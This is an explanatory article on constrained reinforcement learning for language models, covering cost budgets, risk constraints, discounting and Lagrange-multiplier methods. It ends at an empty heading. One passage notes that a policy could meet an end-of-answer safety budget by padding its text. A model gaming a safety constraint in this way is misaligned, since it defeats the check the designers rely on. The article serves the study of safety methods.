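# Safety constraints in reinforcement learning: cost budgets, safety-augmented decision processes and language models

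## Background: decision processes, safety costs and text generation

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns how to act from the rewards and costs that follow its actions. In constrained reinforcement learning, the agent must also keep some measure of harm below a limit that the designer sets in advance. The mathematics comes from operations research and engineering, where a controller might have to raise a network's throughput without letting delays grow too long. Researchers now also apply it to large language models. The model is the agent, writing text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and the limit applies to harm in the text.

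The boldest claims in this area are that a method guarantees safety with probability one. In *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) present a method that they say makes a language model's responses safe "almost surely", the mathematical term for probability one. Their proof relies on the model's internal activations, so its value depends on whether a result about activations also holds for the text a user reads. Judging that requires some terms, most of which predate language models.

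### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process (MDP) describes a problem in which an agent makes a sequence of decisions. At each step $t$, the process is in a state $s_t$ and the agent picks an action $a_t$. A transition rule then gives the probability of each possible next state. The process is called "Markov" because these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. The agent's policy $\pi$ assigns a probability to each action in each state. An episode is one run of the process from start to finish.

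Each step yields a reward, a number that is higher the better the step served the task. Much of the safety literature turns the sign around and works with a task cost, which is the negative of the reward, so that the agent minimises where it would otherwise maximise. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 multiplies a cost that falls $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, so that distant costs weigh less. The value function gives the discounted task cost that a policy can expect from a given state onwards:

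$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^{t}\,C_{\text{task}}(s_t,a_t)\;\Big|\;s_0=s\Big].$$

The lowest value that any policy can reach, $V^*$, satisfies the Bellman equation, in which $s'$ stands for the next state:

$$V^{*}(s)=\min_{a}\Big(C_{\text{task}}(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V^{*}(s')\big]\Big).$$

The lowest achievable cost from a state is the cost of the best next action plus the discounted lowest achievable cost from the state that action leads to. This sum does not depend on the past, because costs already incurred add the same amount to every possible continuation and so cannot change which one is best. An agent that picks the minimising action in each state therefore acts optimally without memory or randomisation. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, note that this holds under mild assumptions and call it central to all reinforcement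 learning algorithms, because it replaces a search over whole futures with a comparison of single steps.

### A separate limit on safety cost

The argument about past costs no longer holds once the agent's total cost is limited. An agent that has used most of its budget should behave differently from one in the same state that has used none.

Altman (1999), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, gave the subject its standard treatment. A single controller minimises one cost subject to inequality constraints on others. With one safety cost, a number charged at each step for harm or risk, and a cost budget $d$, the constrained MDP reads:

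$$\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t C_{\text{task}}(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t C_{\text{safety}}(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d.$$

The constraint as written limits the average cost over episodes, and stricter versions exist. Sootla and colleagues give the safety cost its own discount factor. A designer can also impose several constraints, each with its own budget, such as one for toxicity and one for privacy.

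Subtracting a weighted safety cost from the reward and solving an ordinary MDP would be simpler, but the weight is hard to choose in practice. According to *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Optimization under Uncertainty* (2020), a large weight makes the policy over-conservative, and a small one lets it ignore the constraint. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) recommends constraints because the designer then doesn't have to choose penalty coefficients by hand. Its algorithm still includes a penalty in the reward, but the designer specifies the limit and training determines the size of the penalty.

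An experiment in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) shows how poorly a penalty's weight can predict behaviour. The task had one penalty for entering lava and another tied to a battery, and the experiment tested nine fixed weights on the lava penalty, from 0 to 1. When the weights applied to the raw rewards, even the smallest non-zero weight, 0.01, reduced visits to the lava almost to their minimum. This was partly due to the blending method. When the weights applied instead to advantages, which measure how much better an action is than the typical action in the same state, the lava rate rose again for weights up to 0.5, but only if the battery penalty was also active. With either method, a designer could not have told from the weights alone which one would produce a particular lava rate.

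There is also an objection of principle that better tuning would not remove. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post that draws on Altman's book, makes it with a two-state example in which only the first step counts. In the left state the agent may stay or move right; in the right state it can only stay. The agent earns a task score and a second score, and the second must average at least zero. Staying in the left state earns 0 on both, staying in the right state earns 1 on both, and moving from left to right earns 1 on the task but −1 on the second score.

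If three episodes in four start on the left, an agent that always moves right earns 1 on the task, but its second score averages −0.5, which breaks the constraint. An agent that always stays satisfies the constraint but earns only 0.25. The best policy stays with probability 2/3, which earns 0.5 and brings the average second score to exactly zero. If the two scores are instead added together, with a weight $\lambda$ on the second, then in episodes that start on the left, moving right earns $1-\lambda$ and staying earns 0. The agent therefore always moves if $\lambda$ is below 1 and always stays if it is above 1. At exactly 1 all policies earn the same, so no weight makes staying with probability 2/3 the uniquely best policy.

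The best policy in this example also depends on where episodes begin. If only 60% of them start on the left, the optimal probability of staying falls to 1/3, although neither state has changed. An ordinary MDP has one policy that is optimal for every starting distribution. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) reports that limits on expected quantities can even produce a unique optimal policy that violates Bellman's principle of optimality, while limits on each sample path do not.

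A memoryless policy chooses actions by looking only at the current state. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* credits Altman with the proof that, with finitely many states and actions, a shared discount factor and a limit on expected cost, such policies suffice as long as they may randomise. Sootla and colleagues doubt whether memoryless policies can be optimal under a constraint, but they work with continuous spaces and separate discount factors, which the proof does not cover. Even in the finite case, a constraint breaks the step-by-step recursion that makes ordinary MDPs easy to solve. Adding the unspent budget to the state is one way to restore it.

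### Text generation as a decision process

A language model might answer the prompt "Can I mix bleach and ammonia?" with four tokens: "Never", "mix", "them" and an end marker. (A real model might split the words differently.) In the token-level MDP, the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the action is the next token. The initial state is the prompt alone. Choosing "Never" adds that word to the state, choosing "mix" adds another, and choosing the end marker ends the episode. Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, define the same process formally, with the vocabulary as the set of actions, all sequences of tokens as the set of states, and the language model as the policy.

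The state has to contain the whole text so far. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) points out that the latest token alone would not be a Markov state, because it carries too little of the history. For example, the answers "Never mix them" and "Just mix them" both end in the token "them", but the second could seriously injure a reader who asked about hazardous chemicals.

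The transition involves no chance. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) writes this out: the probability of reaching the old text plus the chosen token, given that token, is 1. All the randomness lies in the sampling. The model might give "Never" a probability of 0.9 and "Just" a probability of 0.1, and a random draw settles which one appears. With $\oplus$ for appending a token $y$, the Bellman equation loses its expectation over next states:

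$$V^{*}(s)=\min_{y}\big(C_{\text{task}}(s,y)+\gamma\,V^{*}(s\oplus y)\big).$$

This picture fits only a single response, because a user's reply or a tool's output would add outside randomness to the text. *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (Chua, Wang and Yao, 2025) makes the transition random to model changes of domain, such as misspelt or adversarial input.

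Ji and colleagues turn the token-level process into a constrained MDP by adding a task cost and a safety cost. The task cost is zero until the end marker, when it scores the complete answer. The safety cost can be non-zero at any token, so it can flag a harmful response before the model finishes writing it. In an invented example, "Never mix them" might have a safety cost of 0 at every token, while the three words of "Just mix them" have safety costs of 0, 2 and 3. Without discounting, the second answer's total reaches 5 at the third token, which exceeds a budget of $d = 4$.

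Some work treats the whole answer as a single action, so the episode ends after one step. *CPGD* (2025) describes this response-level MDP alongside the token-level one. The response-level MDP is enough for scoring finished answers, but it has no intermediate steps at which a method could detect that the budget is running out and adjust the rest of the answer to stay within it.

### Reward models, hidden states and critics

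Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, so developers train a network, the reward model, to score answers. The usual training data are comparisons. People see two answers to a prompt $x$ and choose one, and the Bradley-Terry model turns the two scores into a probability that the chosen answer $y_c$ beats the rejected answer $y_r$:

$$\Pr(y_c\text{ beats }y_r)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}},\qquad \Delta=r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r).$$

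Here $r$ is the reward model's score and $\Delta$ is the difference between the two answers' scores. Scores of 2 and 0 give a probability of about 0.88, and so do scores of 102 and 100, because the probability depends only on the difference. Comparisons alone therefore don't determine the zero point of the scale, which matters when someone wants to compare a learned score with a fixed budget. A cost model, the safety counterpart of a reward model, is a learned network that scores how harmful a text is.

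In reinforcement learning from human feedback, as *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (2025) describes it, developers first fine-tune the language model on example answers, then fit the reward model to the comparisons, and then train the language model by reinforcement learning to score well on the reward model. The reward model normally gives one score to the full answer. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) observes that this, with a discount factor of 1, makes the problem a contextual bandit, a decision process with a single step. Chua and colleagues note, among other known weaknesses, that reward models fitted to limited annotations can reward tone, formality or length instead of what the annotators cared about.

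A language model does not work on text directly. It computes internal activations from the text so far, its hidden states, and derives the next token's probabilities from them. In a transformer, the network design behind current language models, each layer computes two vectors for every token, a key and a value. When the network processes a later token, it mixes the earlier values together, weighting each by how well its key matches the new token. The key-value cache stores these vectors so that the model need not recompute them at every step. Ji and colleagues write the whole process as a dynamical system:

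$$[h_{t+1},\,o_{t+1}]=f_{\text{LLM}}(h_t,y_t),\qquad y_t\sim\text{SoftMax}(W o_t).$$

$h_t$ is the key-value cache across all layers, and $f_{\text{LLM}}$ is all the layers combined. The matrix $W$ turns $o_t$ into one score per vocabulary token, and softmax converts the scores to probabilities. Ji and colleagues call $o_t$ the logits, though that word usually means the scores after multiplication by $W$. Their implementation takes $o_t$ from the last layer's hidden states.

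Other researchers use "hidden states" to mean something smaller than the key-value cache. Chen and colleagues use the activations of one layer at the last token of a sentence, which form a single vector of fixed length. After "Never mix them", the key-value cache still holds separate entries for "Never", while the single vector represents that word's effect in the same numbers as the rest of the text. Two texts that differ in a way that matters for safety could therefore, in principle, have similar vectors.

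A critic is a network trained to predict the future cost or reward of a partial trajectory, so it can stand in for the value function. A table of values is impractical for text, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $10^{18}$ four-token answers to a single prompt. Ji and colleagues give their critic $h_t$, $o_t$ and the remaining budget, and they chose hidden states over raw text to keep the network small and fast. Given the partial answer "Just mix", a good critic for safety cost would predict a high cost before "them" appears. A critic trained on a finite sample of text only approximates the exact value function that the Bellman equation describes.

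## Choosing what the budget must limit

A budget of 4 can mean several things, because the same policy may produce one answer with a safety cost of 0 and another with a cost of 50. The designer has to decide whether the budget limits the average cost, the frequency of overspending, the severity of the worst answers or the cost of each answer. This choice determines which policy is best, and often how much task performance that policy loses.

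Let $G$ be the safety cost of a whole episode:

$$G=\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,C_{\text{safety}}(s_t,a_t).$$

It varies between episodes because the policy samples its actions and, with a language model, because prompts differ.

### Averages, tails and certainties

The constrained MDP in the previous section has an expected-cost constraint, $\mathbb{E}[G]\le d$. A chance constraint limits how often episodes overspend:

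$$\Pr(G>d)\le\delta.$$

With $\delta=0.05$, at most one episode in twenty may exceed the budget. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, developed algorithms for chance constraints and for limits on conditional value at risk (CVaR), a risk measure used in finance. Both rest on the value at risk, the smallest threshold that the cost stays within with probability at least $\alpha$:

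$$\text{VaR}_{\alpha}(G)=\min\{z:\Pr(G\le z)\ge\alpha\}.$$

Requiring $\text{VaR}_{\alpha}(G)\le d$ is the same as imposing a chance constraint with $\delta=1-\alpha$. As Chow and colleagues point out, value at risk ignores how large the costs beyond the threshold are. Conditional value at risk takes them into account:

$$\text{CVaR}_{\alpha}(G)=\min_{\nu}\Big\{\nu+\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(G-\nu,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

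The minimum occurs at $\nu=\text{VaR}_{\alpha}(G)$, and its value is the average cost of the worst $1-\alpha$ share of episodes. With $\alpha=0.95$, the constraint $\text{CVaR}_{\alpha}(G)\le d$ keeps the average cost of the worst 5% of episodes within the budget $d$.

An almost-sure constraint leaves no share of episodes out:

$$\Pr(G\le d)=1.$$

Suppose that a policy's answers cost 0 in 90% of episodes, 4 in 8% and 50 in the remaining 2%. With a budget of 4, the four constraints give these verdicts:

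| Constraint | What it looks at | Value | Satisfied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | Average over all episodes | 1.32 | Yes |
| Chance, $\delta=0.05$ | Share of episodes above 4 | 2% | Yes |
| CVaR, $\alpha=0.95$ | Average of the worst 5% | 22.4 | No |
| Almost sure | Largest cost with positive probability | 50 | No |

If the rare cost of 50 doubled to 100, the average would rise to 2.32 and the CVaR to 42.4, but the share of episodes above the budget would still be 2%.

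A policy that satisfies the almost-sure constraint satisfies all the others with the same $d$. One that satisfies the CVaR constraint also satisfies the expected-cost constraint and the matching chance constraint. Neither of those two implies the other. A policy that incurs a cost of 5 in half of all episodes and 0 in the rest averages 2.5, which is within the budget, but it exceeds the budget too often to satisfy the chance constraint. One that incurs a cost of 1,000 in 2% of episodes and 0 in the rest satisfies the chance constraint, but its average of 20 is over the budget.

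An expected-cost constraint gives some protection against extreme costs. If costs are never negative and the budget is $d$, Markov's inequality limits the share of episodes that cost $x$ or more to at most $d/x$. With a budget of 4, up to a tenth of answers could still cost 40.

### How the constraint changes the best policy

Consider a single decision between two actions, with a safety budget of 0.5. The risky action has a reward of 1 and a safety cost of 1, while the safe action has a reward of 0 and a cost of 0. A policy that takes the risky action with probability $p$ has an expected reward and an expected cost of $p$, so the best choice under the expected-cost constraint is $p=0.5$. This policy incurs a cost of 1, twice the budget, in half of all episodes.

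Under the almost-sure constraint, the risky action must have probability zero, so the best policy always takes the safe action and gets no reward. The other constraints allow probabilities in between. A chance constraint with $\delta=0.05$ allows $p=0.05$. A CVaR constraint at $\alpha=0.95$ allows only $p=0.025$, because the policy may take the risky action in at most half of the worst 5% of episodes.

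Only the almost-sure optimum avoids randomisation here, and McMahan and Zhu (2023) prove a more general result in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. If a budget must hold with certainty at every step, then for any randomised policy there is a deterministic one with at least as much reward and no more cost. Wherever the randomised policy might take several actions, the deterministic one takes the action that leads to the highest value. That action must be within the budget because the constraint already applied to every action the randomised policy might take. The argument fails for a budget on average cost, because safe draws can offset risky ones.

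McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, treats randomisation as a defect and gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. Unpredictability is a weaker objection for language models, which sample their words anyway. But softmax gives every token a positive probability, so if any possible answer exceeds the budget, a model that samples from the full softmax distribution violates an almost-sure constraint, however unlikely that answer is. An enforcement method therefore has to set some probabilities to exactly zero.

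Expected cost also averages over prompts. Suppose that 1% of prompts ask for dangerous instructions, that the model complies every time at a cost of 30, and that all its other answers cost 0. The average is 0.3, so this behaviour satisfies an expected-cost budget of 0.5. It also satisfies a chance constraint with $\delta=0.05$. The CVaR at $\alpha=0.95$ is 6, which is far over the budget. An almost-sure constraint forbids the dangerous answers even if only a millionth of prompts ask for them.

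### Limiting the total and limiting every step

A designer might also want the budget to hold throughout an episode and not only at its end. McMahan and Zhu call this an anytime constraint. With discounting included, it reads:

$$\Pr\Big(\sum_{k=0}^{t}\gamma^{k}C_{\text{safety}}(s_k,a_k)\le d\ \text{ for all } t\Big)=1.$$

If safety costs are never negative, limiting the running total at every step is the same as the almost-sure constraint. The running total never falls, so if the final total is within $d$, every earlier total was too. Conversely, if every running total is within $d$, so is the final one. The answer "Just mix them" from the previous section has running totals of 0, 2 and 5. The last exceeds the budget of 4, and no later token can lower it. Sootla and colleagues use this equivalence to replace one constraint on the total with a constraint at every step.

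*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) states that the total cost stays within the budget exactly when no step costs more than the budget remaining at that point. A fixed cap on each step is a different constraint. For example, five tokens that cost 1 each all satisfy a cap of 1, but their total exceeds a budget of 4.

The equivalence fails if costs can be negative. McMahan and Zhu use negative costs to model refuelling stops. A car with a 50-litre tank that burns 60 litres and then takes on 20 has a net consumption of 40, which is below its capacity, but it runs out of fuel before it can refuel. Similarly, a cost model might score a closing safety warning at −2, lowering the total for "Just mix them" from 5 to 3. The answer would then satisfy a limit on the total even though it still contains the dangerous advice. Learned scores can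 easily be negative, because training on comparisons does not fix their zero point. To make the two constraints coincide, a designer has to choose a zero point and then set any scores below it to zero.

### Setting the number

A budget is easiest to interpret when the cost counts events. *Assured RL* (Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada, 2020) uses a damage signal that equals 1 when the agent makes an unsafe transition and 0 otherwise. Damage ends the episode, so it can occur at most once, and the expected total damage equals the probability that the episode becomes unsafe. A text version would assign a cost of 1 to the first harmful token and 0 to everything after it, so a budget of $d=0.001$ would mean at most one harmful answer in a thousand.

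If the cost model counts every harmful token, an answer with ten of them adds ten to the count. The expected count per answer is at least as large as the probability that an answer contains any harmful token, as Wachi and colleagues show for visits to unsafe states. A limit on the expected count therefore also limits that probability, but more tightly than the designer may have intended.

These readings apply to budgets on average cost. If costs are only 0 or 1, almost-sure budgets of 0.001 and 0.9 are the same constraint, because both rule out any harm. An almost-sure budget above zero is useful only if costs come in degrees or the designer will accept some number of harmful events. At $d=0$, the expected-cost and almost-sure constraints are the same, since nonnegative costs can average zero only if they are zero with probability one.

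A fixed budget can block a harmless answer just because it is long. If a cost model gives each harmless token a background score of 0.01, an answer of 50 tokens accumulates 0.5 and one of 500 tokens accumulates 5, which exceeds a budget of 4. The designer could subtract the background score or let the budget grow with length, though a growing budget would also allow more real harm in longer answers.

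Small changes to an almost-sure budget can have large effects. In the example with two actions, the best expected-cost policy improves smoothly as the budget rises from 0.5 to 1, but the best almost-sure policy earns 0 until the budget reaches 1, when it earns 1. McMahan and Zhu prove that the best achievable value under an anytime constraint is in general a discontinuous function of costs and budgets. An error of 0.01 in a cost model's scores could therefore determine whether an action is available.

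This result concerns the worst case, and the paper's experiments suggest that the effect is often mild. The experiments repeated a choice like the one above at every step, with the risky action's rewards and costs drawn at random between 0 and 1. They compared two policies. One used a budget about 9% smaller, so it was certain to stay within the original limit. The other was an approximate policy that earned at least the optimal value but could exceed the limit by up to 10%. Over horizons of 10 to 50 steps, the two earned similar rewards even in the worst of ten trials. The small safety margin reduced rewards only slightly in these problems, where many small choices could make up for one lost option.

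The budget during training need not equal the final one. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, start with a strict budget and raise it towards the target in stages. After each round of training, a controller compares the accumulated cost with the scheduled budget. It loosens the budget if the cost is well below the schedule and tightens it if well above. They had noticed that lower budgets usually led to smaller bursts of safety cost, and they report that the schedule can improve safety during training. They assume that the agent can solve the task at every budget on the schedule. Feasibility, meaning whether any policy can meet a given budget, depends on the environment as well as on $d$.

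### What discounting does to a budget

Discounting can shrink late costs to almost nothing over the length of an ordinary answer. With $\gamma=0.99$, a cost loses half its weight every 69 tokens. A cost of 100 adds 100 to the sum at the first token but only about 0.66 at token 500. A budget of 4 would therefore allow a cost of about 600 at token 500 if no other token incurred a cost. With $\gamma=0.999$, the cost of 100 at token 500 would still add about 61.

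Discounting also shrinks the total cost of harm spread evenly through an answer. A cost of 0.04 at each of 500 tokens adds up to 20 without discounting, but at $\gamma=0.99$ the sum is only 3.97, just within a budget of 4. A method can still keep the discounted sum within the budget with probability one, but a dangerous instruction is no less dangerous to the reader because it comes in the last paragraph.

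Discounting is partly a mathematical convenience. It keeps an infinite sum finite, and Wachi and colleagues note that if rewards and safety costs share a discount factor, a weighted combination of them has a single value function, which helps multiplier methods. It also lets an algorithm ignore the distant future. McMahan and Zhu cut off an infinite episode once the remaining discounted cost is certain to be below some small $\varepsilon$. With $\gamma=0.99$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and a maximum cost of 100 per step, the cut-off comes after about 1,150 steps. From then on, the agent could incur the maximum cost at every step and exceed the discounted budget by at most 0.1.

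Chow and colleagues choose the discount factor to suit the application. They discount costs in their CVaR problem because current costs often matter more than future ones in finance and marketing. They use $\gamma=1$ in their chance-constrained problem because engineers who use such constraints for safety often consider future threats as important as present ones. The second argument applies better to text generation. A language model's answer has a maximum length, so its total cost is finite without discounting, and a designer can set the safety discount factor to 1 even if the task's discount factor is lower.

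### Several constraints, and costs that arrive at the end

A designer who wants to limit both toxicity and privacy leaks could add the two costs together and set one budget. A combined budget of 8 would allow an answer with a toxicity cost of 8 and no privacy cost, which separate budgets of 4 for each cost would not allow.

Under separate chance constraints, the allowed violation rates can add up. If at most 5% of answers may break the toxicity limit and at most 5% the privacy limit, up to 10% may break at least one. The designer could allow 2.5% for each to keep the combined share within 5%. Almost-sure constraints don't have this problem, because two limits that each hold with probability one also hold together with probability one.

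However, anytime constraints can make it much harder to find a suitable policy. McMahan and Zhu prove that merely finding a policy that satisfies two or more of them is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Their setting allows negative costs and budgets. If a language model can always refuse at no cost under any of the constraints, a policy of refusing everything is obviously feasible, but useless.

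Sometimes the cost model scores only finished answers, so the only non-zero cost in the sum comes at the last token. The almost-sure and every-step constraints still coincide, but the running total stays at zero until the answer is complete, so it cannot be used to detect earlier that the answer is going wrong. A critic that predicts the final score from a partial answer can be used for this, though its predictions may be wrong.

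Discounting is especially harmful here because it reduces the same score more for longer answers. At $\gamma=0.99$, a final score of 10 counts as 3.7 after 100 tokens and as less than 0.07 after 500. Both answers would fall within a budget of 4, and a policy could learn to satisfy the constraint by padding its text. Setting $\gamma=1$ avoids this when the score is given at the end of the answer.

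### When a stricter constraint is worth its cost

Wachi and colleagues write that constraints that must hold with probability one usually give more safety and lower rewards, and that the choice of constraint should depend on how much safety the problem requires. They don't measure how much reward is lost. In the example with two actions, the almost-sure constraint lost all the reward because the safe action earned nothing. If the safe action had earned 0.95, the expected-cost optimum would have earned 0.975 and the almost-sure optimum 0.95. The reward lost to a stricter constraint therefore depends mostly on how much the best safe alternative earns.

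An expected-cost constraint suits harms that add up and that good episodes can offset, such as a chatbot's occasional brusque replies. A chance constraint makes sense if failures are about equally bad and a known rate of them is tolerable. If a few failures could be far worse than the rest, CVaR is the better choice because it takes into account how bad they are. Chow and colleagues applied CVaR to an advertising problem and report that their algorithms kept worst-case revenue above a company's yearly target.

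An almost-sure constraint is most justified where even one failure is unacceptable. Sootla and colleagues give the example of landing an aircraft, where a 99% success rate may not be enough. Instructions that could seriously injure a reader are a plausible equivalent in text. But a strict constraint also makes false alarms more harmful. If the cost model wrongly gives a harmless medical answer a cost above the budget, an almost-sure constraint rules that answer out, whereas an expected-cost constraint allows it as long as enough other answers have low costs.

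The guarantee may also apply only to the finished policy. According to Wachi and colleagues, algorithms that limit accumulated cost are typically designed to be safe after training has converged, while those that limit cost at each step are typically designed to be safe during training as well. This difference matters more for a robot that can damage itself while it learns than for a language model whose training samples no user reads.

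Stricter constraints also make the best policy harder to compute. For problems with finitely many states and actions, McMahan notes that linear programming finds the best randomised policy under expected-cost constraints in polynomial time. Optimising under even one anytime constraint is NP-hard, because it contains the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. McMahan gives an efficient approximation method for deterministic policies under one expected-cost, almost-sure or anytime constraint. The method works because a policy's cost from any state can be computed from the costs of the states that follow, by taking their average or maximum. It does not extend to chance constraints, for which even approximate solutions are provably hard to compute.

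## Enforcing an average budget with a Lagrange multiplier

A common way to enforce an expected-cost constraint is to penalize the agent for its safety cost and adjust the penalty weight until the average cost meets the budget. This weight is the Lagrange multiplier, $\lambda$, and it replaces a hand-picked weight.

### From a constraint to a price

Let $J(\pi)$ be a policy's expected task cost and $J_C(\pi)$ its expected safety cost. The Lagrangian combines them:

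$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J(\pi)+\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big),\qquad \lambda\ge 0.$$

Imagine an opponent who sees the policy and then picks $\lambda$ to make $L$ as large as possible. If the policy overspends on average, the bracket is positive and the opponent can make $L$ as large as they like. If the policy is within the budget, they can do no better than $\lambda=0$, which leaves only the task cost. A policy that does well against this opponent must therefore satisfy the constraint, so the constrained problem is equivalent to

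$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{\lambda\ge 0}\ L(\pi,\lambda).$$

Algorithms usually work on the reversed problem, called the dual, in which the multiplier comes first:

$$\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \min_{\pi}\ L(\pi,\lambda).$$

Once $\lambda$ is fixed, the term $-\lambda d$ is a constant. If the two costs share a discount factor, what remains is an ordinary MDP with a cost of $C_{\text{task}}+\lambda C_{\text{safety}}$ at each step, and any reinforcement learning algorithm can work on it. The outer problem has only one unknown number per constraint. Its objective is concave, so an algorithm that keeps moving uphill cannot get stuck at a local maximum. The slope at $\lambda$ is the average overspending of the best policy at that price, which leads to the update

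$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\big(0,\ \lambda_k+\eta\,(J_C(\pi_k)-d)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. The algorithm improves the policy at the current price, estimates its average safety cost from sampled episodes, changes the price and repeats. Methods that take only a step or two of policy improvement per round go by the name "primal-dual", after the primal variable (the policy) and the dual variable (the multiplier).

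Suppose the budget is 1, the step size is 0.5 and the multiplier starts at 0. The agent at first ignores safety and averages a safety cost of 3, so the multiplier rises to $0+0.5\times(3-1)=1$. A unit of safety cost now counts as much as a unit of task cost. The policy becomes more cautious and averages a safety cost of 0.5, so the multiplier falls to $1+0.5\times(0.5-1)=0.75$. The multiplier stops changing only when the average safety cost is exactly 1, or when the multiplier is 0 and the average safety cost stays below the budget.

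### What a zero duality gap guarantees

Reversing the minimum and the maximum could change the answer. For a policy within the budget, the bracket in the Lagrangian is zero or negative, so the dual problem can never give a higher value than the true optimal task cost. The difference between the two is the duality gap. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the gap is zero if rewards and costs are bounded and Slater's condition holds, meaning that some policy has an average cost strictly below the budget. A language model that can always refuse at no cost meets this condition for any positive budget. If costs are never negative, no policy can have an average cost below zero, so the theorem does not cover $d=0$.

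The result is surprising because expected cost is not a convex function of the policy, and non-convex problems often have a duality gap. The proof replaces the policy with its occupation measure, the discounted frequency with which it visits each state and takes each action there. Expected costs are linear in these frequencies. For any two policies, there is also a third whose frequencies are a weighted average of theirs, so its task and safety costs are the same weighted average of theirs. The lowest achievable task cost is therefore a convex function of the budget, which together with Slater's condition implies that the gap is zero.

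The choice between two actions from the previous section shows how little this says about any particular policy. The risky action has a reward of 1 (a task cost of −1) and a safety cost of 1, the safe action has neither, and the budget is 0.5. If $p$ is the probability of the risky action, then

$$L(p,\lambda)=-p+\lambda\,(p-0.5).$$

The Lagrangian is minimized at $p=1$ when $\lambda$ is below 1 and at $p=0$ when $\lambda$ is above 1. The dual problem reaches its maximum, −0.5, at $\lambda=1$. The constrained optimum, $p=0.5$, also has a task cost of −0.5, so the duality gap is zero. But at $\lambda=1$ the Lagrangian equals −0.5 for every $p$, so the correct multiplier does not determine the correct policy.

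Training can also keep producing unsafe policies indefinitely. If the multiplier starts at 0 and the step size is 0.6, the multiplier rises to 1.2 and then alternates between 0.9 and 1.2 forever. Each time, the policy switches between always taking the risky action and never taking it. Every second policy therefore has an average cost of 1, twice the budget, even though the duality gap is zero.

Paternain and colleagues extend their theorem to neural networks. If a network can match any policy's action probabilities to within $\varepsilon$ in every state, the loss from solving the dual problem is at most proportional to $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. They concede that many common networks are not this flexible, because they output only the mean of a distribution and sometimes its variance. Their convergence result also assumes that reinforcement learning comes close to the best policy for every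 value of the multiplier. In their test, an agent had to reach a goal by a safe bridge or a shorter, unsafe one. The duality gap effectively vanished when they computed the best path exactly for each multiplier, and it shrank more slowly when they took only one learning step per round.

The duality gap can reappear when the environment is uncertain. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example with a range of possible transition probabilities, where the gap disappears only when the range shrinks to a single value. Adding a token to a text involves no such uncertainty, so the problem would arise for language models only if the process included something like a user's replies.

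### Damping the oscillation

When the policy is a neural network that changes gradually, the multiplier tends to overshoot. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) explains this with control theory. The usual update accumulates past excess cost, which engineers call integral control. The multiplier keeps rising as long as the average cost is above the budget, so it peaks when the cost returns to the budget. The large multiplier then pushes the cost well below the budget, and the multiplier falls until the cost exceeds the budget again. In the paper's plots, the cost and multiplier curves are a quarter of a cycle apart.

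They replace the update with a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, a standard engineering tool:

$$\lambda_k=\max\big(0,\ K_P\Delta_k+K_I I_k+K_D D_k\big).$$

$\Delta_k=J_C(\pi_k)-d$ is how far the current average cost is over budget, $I_k$ is the running sum of $\Delta_k$ (never allowed below zero), and $D_k$ is the rise in average cost since the last round, or zero if the cost fell. The three constants $K$ each set the strength of one term. With $K_P=K_D=0$, the rule is the ordinary update.

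In the earlier example, average costs of 3 and then 0.5 moved the multiplier to 1 and then 0.75. With $K_I=0.5$ and a proportional term of $K_P=0.5$, the multiplier moves to 2 and then 0.5, so it rises and falls faster. The derivative term can raise the multiplier before the cost exceeds the budget. If the running sum is zero and the average cost rises from 0.4 to 0.8, still within the budget of 1, the ordinary update leaves the multiplier at 0, but with $K_P=0.5$ and $K_D=1$ it becomes $-0.1+0.4=0.3$.

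Stooke and colleagues tested the controller in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots earn rewards for reaching goals and incur costs for touching hazards. With the ordinary update, costs oscillated or slowly overshot the limit in most environments. Raising the step size removed the oscillation, but the multiplier then swung between extremes and the robots earned less. Adding proportional control kept costs steady and rewards high over a wide range of step sizes, and derivative control removed the remaining overshoot. However, *Sauté RL* reports no significant difference in performance between the PID multiplier and an ordinary one, even after much tuning.

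Multiplying all rewards by 10 also makes the correct multiplier 10 times as large, though the best policy stays the same, so a controller tuned for the old scale responds too weakly. Stooke and colleagues correct for this by rescaling the cost's influence on each update to match the reward's. With this correction, training ran almost identically on rewards whose scales differed by a factor of 100.

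### Limiting the cost of each update

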